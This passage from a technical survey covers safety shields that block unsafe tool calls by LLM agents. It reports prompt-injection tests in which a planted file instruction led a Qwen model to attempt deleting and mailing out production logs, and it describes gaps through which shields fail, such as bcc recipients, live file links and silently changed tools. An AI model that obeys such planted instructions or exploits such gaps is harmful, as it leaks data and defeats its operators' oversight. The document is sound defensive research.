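| Treats the estimates as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Covers only the logged agent | 0% for that agent | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids pairs seen fewer than 10 times | none | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei's | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

The competent agent succeeded in 99% of episodes behind each of these shields, so a test with that agent alone would not have revealed that two of the shields were useless against an adversary.

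Baheri and Wei's shield withstood the adversary because its lists of candidate successors included the harmful outcomes.

### Seven controllers behind one shield

Baheri and Wei then tested the shield they had built from the scripted agent's logs on live language models. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each at two settings for randomness. Including the scripted agent, there were seven controllers, and each ran 150 episodes. In 39 of the 150, a hidden instruction in the first file told the agent to delete the production logs and mail them out.

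Without the shield, the share of unsafe episodes ranged from 0% to 84.7%. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes was unsafe. At 95% confidence, this puts the unsafe rate below 2% for each controller and below 0.29% on average.

The largest model at the less random setting followed the hidden instruction in 31 of its 39 attacked episodes. The shield blocked the injected deletions, and the model's success rate stayed at 55.3%. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the shield raised success from 3.3% to 38.7%. This model tended to change permissions before it had a confirmation, and after a block it went back to get one. A run ended after four refusals in a row. At the less random setting, the smallest model kept proposing the forbidden chmod and never completed the task.

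These results provide little evidence about α because the models answered with a tool name and no arguments, so the set of letters was finite from the start. A company would still have to test whether its own map classifies real paths, recipients and texts correctly.

### Testing the Markov assumption

If φ keeps all the information that affects what happens next, the previous abstract state should not help predict the next one once the current state and call type are known. To test this, Baheri and Wei take each pair of current state and call type and group its observations by the previous abstract state. They then use a likelihood-ratio test to check whether the next states differ between groups by more than chance. Because they test many pairs, they apply a correction that aims to keep false alarms to 5% of all rejections.

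They also report η̂, the largest L₁ distance between any two groups. To find out how large η̂ would be by chance, they shuffle the labels of the previous states many times and take the value that 95% of the shuffles stay below:

| Abstraction | Pairs tested | Pairs rejected | η̂ | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 160 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Sandbox | 15 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Sandbox without the confirmation predicate | 7 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

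The last row shows a real defect found by the test, and the office assistant could have the same one. If φ did not record confirmations and the file server refused unconfirmed deletions, the result of a deletion would depend on an answer that φ left out. The previous state could still contain some information about that answer, for instance if asking had changed another predicate.

Passing the test proves much less. The test covers only pairs with enough observations, 15 of 96 in the sandbox. It also checks only one step back, so it can miss a job that the agent scheduled three calls earlier. If the logged agent only ever deleted temporary files, a letter covering all deletions would pass even though it hides a distinguishing pair.

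Looking further back requires more data. When Baheri and Wei grouped by the previous call as well as the previous state, no pair on the grid had enough observations left. In the sandbox without the confirmation predicate, η̂ rose to 0.63, but the number of rejected pairs fell from 4 to 2.

The Markov assumption must hold for every reachable history, and any finite set of logs leaves most of them unexamined. The test therefore cannot certify a set of predicates, though one clear difference in what follows two histories that share an abstract state is enough to refute it.

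### The price of a declared violation

An engineer who doubts the Markov assumption can declare a tolerance η. This states that for any two histories in the same abstract state, the probabilities of the next state differ by an L₁ distance of at most η. All possible successors must still be on the list. The risk is then at most

V_T(s₀) + Tη/2.

At a distance of η, at most η/2 of the probability can shift from a harmless successor to a harmful one. Each call can therefore add at most η/2 to the risk, and T calls can add at most Tη/2.

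For the sandbox, with ten calls and a limit of 5%, a tolerance of 0.01 uses up the whole limit. A tolerance of 0.08, the value of η̂ there, would add 40 percentage points. Even 0.08 might be too low, since η̂ covers only one way of grouping the logged histories. The chance level of 0.20 is twenty times the largest tolerance the limit allows, so the test couldn't confirm a tolerance of 0.01. The engineer has to justify such a small value from how the tools work.

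### ProbGuard: predicting what the agent will do

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Pro²Guard*, use logs to predict violations. Their system, later renamed ProbGuard, describes each moment of a run by the truth values of predicates taken from the safety rule. It then learns a Markov chain, which gives the probability of moving from each abstract state to each other one:

P(s → s′) = (n(s, s′) + 1) / (n(s) + k).

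Here n(s, s′) is the number of logged moves from s to s′, n(s) is the total number of logged moves from s, and k is the number of successors that the engineer considers possible. Adding 1 keeps unseen moves from getting a probability of zero. With 30 logged moves from s and three possible successors, a successor that never occurred gets a probability of 1/33, or about 3%.

While the agent runs, ProbGuard looks up the probability that the run will stay safe and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold θ. In one example, a household robot must not run a microwave with a fork inside. The chain gives a 4% risk of this at the start and 34% once the fork is inside, so ProbGuard can intervene before the robot switches the microwave on.

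Unlike Baheri and Wei's model, the chain has no actions. Its probabilities combine the environment's responses and what the logged agent tends to do, so they can change if the company replaces the language model or an attacker plants an instruction. The shield that covered only the logged agent failed against an adversary in the sandbox for the same reason.

ProbGuard also has a statistical bound. With enough data, the learned chain's probability of satisfying the rule is within ε of the true probability, with confidence 1 − δ. The amount of data needed grows with the square of a factor B, which measures how much small errors in the estimated probabilities of single moves can distort the long-run risk.

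For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the household tasks need between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs. In the second application, self-driving, the car stays in the same abstract state more than 99.9% of the time, and B reaches 10⁷ to 10⁸. Wang and Sun therefore use plain frequencies there. This takes only 185 to 1,016 runs, but it gives unseen moves a probability of zero and limits the guarantee to the property that ProbGuard checks at runtime.

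The experiments used 30 runs per task or scenario, which was too few for any of the tested monitors to have the guarantee. Even with enough runs, the bound covers only estimation errors. Wang and Sun point out that it doesn't cover errors from an abstraction that omits delayed effects or relevant history. It also doesn't cover changes in the agent's behaviour after an intervention.

For the household tasks, an agent based on GPT-4o mini gave these results:

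| Intervention | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the run | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the run | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the run | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the run | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The agent completed far more tasks when ProbGuard issued a warning than when it stopped the run at the same threshold. But the agent can ignore a warning, so this version of ProbGuard is not a shield.

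The driving tests used control software that contains no language model. ProbGuard predicted the violations in all seven scenarios. With θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms and gave warnings between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violations. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came with θ = 0.7, but at that setting ProbGuard also flagged every safe scenario.

### An acceptance checklist

Neither system has to sort free-form tool calls into letters, so a company needs further tests for α. Before it deploys the office assistant's shield, it should check at least the following:

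1. The catch-all letter covers everything α can't classify. Testers send unknown tools, arguments of the wrong type, unresolvable paths and commands that α can't parse. Each call must get the catch-all letter, and the shield must block it in every abstract state. A crash or timeout in α must also block the call. The testers also count how often ordinary calls get this letter, since a high share means that α is too coarse.
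2. Every logged transition is on its list. A program replays the logs and compares each next state with Post. A single missing successor refutes C2. If 3,000 independent runs contain none, the share of similar runs with a missing successor is below about 0.1% at 95% confidence, but an attacker may still find one.
3. The final test uses held-out logs. The engineer develops the predicates on one set of runs, applies the Markov test there, and fixes n₀ before opening the second set. Whole runs go into one set or the other, because calls from the same run share a history. If the second set leads to a change in the predicates, the certificate needs new logs.
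4. Live agents run with the shield active. Recordings without blocks are not enough, as Ray proved. The runs should include planted instructions, repeated attempts, parallel calls and a controller that deliberately looks for harm. Testers identify violations from the actual files, mailboxes and accounts, because φ may have missed them. If a learned judge assigns any letters, its calibration needs a fresh check on these runs.
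5. People review the blocked calls, or a random sample of them, and count the spurious blocks for each letter. The letter with the most is the first candidate for a split. The company also compares the number of completed tasks with and without the shield.

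## Keeping the shield valid when the tools change

All these tests describe the tools as they were when tested, and a provider can change the tools afterward. Changing the language model does not invalidate the soundness proof or Baheri and Wei's certificate, since both hold for any controller as long as the tools stay the same.

### Five kinds of change

| Change | Condition at risk | Visible in the tool list? |
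|---|---|---|
| A tool is new | C1 if it has no letter, C2 if it has the wrong one | yes |
| A tool is gone | none, if the shield only blocks calls | yes |
| A tool has a new schema | C1 and C2 | yes |
| A tool has a new description | none directly | yes |
| A tool behaves differently behind the same schema | C2, C3 or C4 | no |

α has no row for a new tool, so C1 holds only if such calls get the catch-all letter. If an engineer gives the tool an existing letter without checking its effects, C2 may fail instead.

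Removing a tool only shrinks the set of possible histories, so conditions that held for all of them still hold. But the assistant may no longer be able to finish its work. Without ask_user, the employee can never confirm anything, so R1 blocks every deletion under /prod. Removal can also be unsafe if the shield relies on the tool. For example, a shield that cancels scheduled deletions has no safe move if the cancelling tool is removed.

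Suppose a new schema gives send_email an optional bcc argument for hidden recipients. If α checks only the "to" field, it gives an email with a supplier in bcc the letter "mail inside", which violates C2. α should therefore assign the catch-all letter to any call with an argument that is not in the tool's row. α must make this check itself because JSON Schema accepts undeclared arguments unless the schema forbids them.

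A new tool description violates none of the four conditions, because α doesn't read descriptions. It may change what the language model proposes, but the proof covers every proposal. However, a learned judge that reads the description may need recalibrating. New wording can also indicate that the tool itself has changed. If the transfer tool now reads amounts in euros instead of cents, a call that α classifies as a payment of 600 cents pays out 600 euros, and the description may be the only place where the change is documented.

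Changes in behaviour are the hardest to notice. The mail server might start copying every message to an archive run by a supplier, which violates C2. The file server might rename the confidentiality label in its responses, so φ no longer detects it and C3 fails. If the mail tool starts looking up recipients by name again, C4 fails. The shield can check each new abstract state against Post, but by then the call has run, and a hidden copy to a supplier may not appear in the response.

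### When a new tool can use an existing letter

Suppose the company adds read_lines(path, from, to), which returns part of a file. It seems natural to give it the letters "read public" and "read confidential", depending on the file's label. In general, calls to a new tool may use an existing letter b if two requirements hold:

- φ(h·c·o) ∈ Post(φ(h), b) for every such call c, every reachable history h and every response o.
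- The old tools still satisfy C2 after histories that include the new tool.

The new tool must also satisfy C1, C3 and C4, like any other.

The second requirement is easy to overlook. C2 applies to every reachable history, and a new tool makes new histories reachable. For example, add_member(list, address) may return "done" and leave the abstract state unchanged. But if the new member is a supplier, the next email to that mailing list goes outside the company. If α still uses an old copy of the list, it wrongly labels this email "mail inside".

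If both requirements hold, the old shield stays sound. Reusing a letter leaves Win, Post and the lists of permitted letters unchanged, so the old shield still wins the abstract game. The two requirements extend C2 to the larger set of calls and histories, and the earlier induction works as before. If the shield permits a call c of the new tool after h, then

φ(h·c·o) ∈ Post(φ(h), b) ⊆ Win.

The first requirement matters only in states where the shield permits b. An engineer who checks only those states has to check again if a later version of the shield permits b in other states.

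Reusing a letter can make the shield less precise. For example, a tool that moves files to an archive, from which the employee can restore them, may share the letter "delete in /prod". The shield then requires confirmation for archiving even if the company wouldn't.

If no existing letter fits, the tool needs a new letter n with its own list of successors. As long as the old letters keep their successors, the engineer can reuse the old winning region and permit n in every state z of Win where

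Post(z, n) ⊆ Win.

In the game solved by hand for R1 and R2, this takes four checks, one for each live state. Solving the game again can give a more permissive shield, because the new tool may offer a safe way out of states that were previously lost. The game has to be solved again if the tool adds successors to old letters or requires another bit in φ. Until the engineer finishes this work, the tool keeps the catch-all letter and the shield blocks it.

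### A link that stays live

Suppose the company adds share_link(path, to), which sends somebody a web link to a file, and extends R2 to bar confidential text from reaching outsiders through the assistant's links. "Mail outside" looks like the right letter for calls with outside recipients.

But an email can contain only information the assistant already has, so R2 allows external email until the assistant has read a confidential file. A link can reveal a file that the assistant has never opened. If share_link("/finance/salaries.xlsx", supplier) is the first call of the session, the supplier gets the salary table. The extended rule forbids this, but a shield that treats the call as "mail outside" would allow it, because "mail outside" has no unsafe successor in the state "nothing confidential read". Links to confidential files therefore need a separate letter that the shield always blocks.

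For a public file, "mail outside" is sound if the link opens a fixed copy made at the time of the call, although the shield will block some harmless links after a confidential read.

If the link opens the current version of the file, "mail outside" is unsound. Suppose the assistant shares /notes/plan.txt with a supplier while the file is public, and the abstract state doesn't change. The employee later pastes salary figures into the file, and the supplier can read them. When the assistant makes its next call, perhaps to read the canteen menu, the rule is already broken, but the successors of "read public" include no unsafe state. C2 therefore fails for "read public", even though nobody has changed that letter. φ doesn't detect the violation either, because the edit doesn't appear in any response.

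The engineer could add a bit to φ that records whether a live link to an outsider is open, which gives eight live states. In the four states with an open link, the employee's next edit can break the rule whatever the assistant does, even if it halts. The algorithm removes these four states, so the shield blocks every live link to an outsider. The catch-all letter blocks the same links with a smaller game.

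Changing the tool is more useful. If the tool shares only fixed copies, or the file server refuses edits to shared files, the abstraction can treat public links as "mail outside".

### How clients learn about changes

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol lets a server change its tool list over time and show different tools to callers with different access rights. But the list must not vary between connections or change as a side effect of other requests on the same connection. This helps a shield because an agent should not be able to unlock new tools by calling an old one.

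Some servers were designed to work that way. *MCP*, a thread on the Cursor code editor's user forum, describes servers that start with a single discovery tool and register the rest after the user or agent opts in. Others add tools after a login or after detecting the type of project. The thread is about a client that ignored new tools announced during a session, so they never reached the model. Under the July version, a server can still offer more tools to a caller with new credentials, but the discovery design appears to break the rule about side effects.

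The previous version of the Model Context Protocol, from November 2025, recommended that servers able to announce changes to their tool list send a notification whenever it changed. According to the protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), a client now has to open a stream and request these notifications. The server's acknowledgement shows which kinds it will send, so the client can tell if it will receive none. Even a server that supports the notifications is only advised to send them.

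Notifications can also get lost. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists the removal of the mechanism that redelivered missed messages over web connections, so a shield should fetch the whole tool list again after any interruption.

The client can also use an expiry time, because every tool list now includes a field, ttlMs, that gives the number of milliseconds the client may consider the list fresh. The specification's example is 300,000, or five minutes. Model Context Protocol's *2549 TTL for list results*, the proposal that introduced the field, describes it as an estimate, not a guarantee, since the server may change the list earlier. The proposal also lets clients keep using an old list if they can't fetch a new one. A cautious shield would instead block that server's tools until the client has a current list.

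Long tool lists arrive in several pages, and if the tools change between one page and the next, the combined list can have gaps or duplicates. A gap doesn't endanger safety if α maps every unlisted tool to the catch-all letter.

Even a client that receives every notification can call a tool based on an outdated definition. The server may change the tool just before the call arrives, and the call contains the tool's name and arguments but not the version of the definition that the client checked.

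### Pinning definitions and code

Tool definitions in the Model Context Protocol have no field for a version or a hash (a short fingerprint computed from data). Servers can identify themselves in their responses, but *mcp types*, part of the protocol's Python library documentation, warns that this information is self-reported and unverified. Programs may use it for display, logging and debugging, but never for security.

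The company can compute its own hash of each definition, including the description, schemas and hints, with the fields in a fixed order. It stores the hash in the tool's row of the effect table. Whenever the shield fetches the list, it compares the hashes:

1. If the name and hash match, the tool keeps its letters.
2. If the name is new or the hash differs, the tool gets the catch-all letter until an engineer has reviewed it.
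3. If a tool has disappeared from the list, the shield rejects calls to it.

The row should also include the server's address. Two servers may both offer a tool called "search", and according to the specification, the names that servers report for themselves may not be unique.

Some alarms will be false, for instance when a provider corrects a spelling mistake in a description. The engineer can then approve the new hash without changing the game.

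A hash of a tool's definition can't detect a change in the code behind it. The company can control that code by running the server itself from a fixed build, turning off automatic updates and repeating the sandbox trials before each upgrade. Outside services that the server uses, such as a bank, can still change their behaviour. If the provider runs the server, the company can't inspect every update and has to rely on the provider or allow for worse effects in the model.

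Providers can make changes safer by putting a version in the tool's name, as in DATA_EXPORT_v2, one of the specification's examples of a valid name. If the provider withdraws the old tool and publishes the changed one under a new name, calls to the old name fail and the new tool gets the catch-all letter. The shield then has to handle a removal and an addition, rather than a known tool whose behavior has changed.

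### Tools that the agent loads during a run

An agent with hundreds of tools may have only a few of them in context at a time. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* documents this feature for Claude models. Tool definitions from five typical servers can take up about 55,000 tokens before the model does any work, and the model gets worse at choosing the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50. With tool search, the model starts with a search tool and perhaps a few common ones. Each search then adds the definitions of matching tools to the model's context, up to five by default.

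Loading a deferred tool doesn't change the alphabet. The program that runs the agent sends every tool's full definition with each request, including those of up to 10,000 deferred tools, so an engineer can prepare rows for all of them in advance. For servers attached through Anthropic's connector, the program sets deferral for the whole server, so the shield should fetch that server's tool list itself.

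The shield's alphabet must not depend on which tools are currently in the context. According to Anthropic's *tool search*, loaded tools remain available until the system condenses the part of the conversation where the agent found them. The agent then has to search for them again. An alphabet based on the context would therefore change several times during a long run, even though the tools themselves stayed the same.

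Tools can share letters, so a larger catalogue doesn't necessarily need a larger table. If 10,000 tools all fit the eight letters of the hand-solved game, the table still has 32 entries. Most of the work then goes into establishing each tool's effects. Tool definitions are also text from a provider, so if the provider is untrusted, φ should mark the context as tainted when they are loaded.

### Shields that adapt while they run

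Some shields can change without a complete new solution. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, developed one for agents that choose actions with certain probabilities, and MENTOR later adapted the idea to language agents. The method starts with a known graph of states and actions. From the graph and a rule, it computes a strategy template, which marks

- actions that the agent must never take,
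- actions that it must eventually stop taking,
- groups of actions from which it must keep choosing if it keeps returning to the states that offer them.

During a run, the shield sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero. It makes an action of the second kind less likely each time the agent takes it, and makes a required group more likely each time the agent skips it. An operator can adjust the strength of these changes, for example to send a robot to its charger sooner when the battery is low.

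The shield can also take on a new rule during a run by computing a template for it on the same graph and combining that with the existing template. The guarantee still holds only if the current state is in the combined winning region, from which the agent can still satisfy all the rules. The company could introduce R2 after the assistant has read the salary table, because the assistant can still avoid external email. If it introduced R1 while an unconfirmed deletion was pending, a shield that can only block calls would be too late.

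The method also handles lost actions. If an action is permanently unavailable, for example because a provider has withdrawn a tool, the shield marks it as unsafe and resolves any conflicts this causes. If the action is only temporarily unavailable, for example because a tool is offline, the shield leaves it out until it returns.

But Anand and colleagues don't describe how to add an action missing from the original graph. The engineer still has to work out a new tool's possible successors and extend the graph. If the company knows a tool is coming, the engineer can include it from the start and mark it as unavailable.

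The researchers tested the shield on a simulated robot that moves around a grid. The rules they added in some tests only required the robot to keep visiting more places, and these rules never reduced the winning region. The tests are therefore weak evidence about adding prohibitions such as R1 and R2 during a run.

MENTOR builds its shield once for each manual and set of tool schemas and reuses it for every task, so the shield must be rebuilt when a schema changes. Its token shield also depends on how the language model writes tool calls, so engineers have to reimplement it for a model that uses a different format.

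If a provider changes how a tool behaves, the observations behind Baheri and Wei's certificate no longer describe the tool. The engineer has to review the list of successors and collect new observations. Until there are enough of them, the calculation has to assume the worst case for that tool.

The company can avoid some of these difficulties by introducing a new shield only between sessions. But scheduled deletions and open links can outlast a session, so the new shield's starting state has to account for them.
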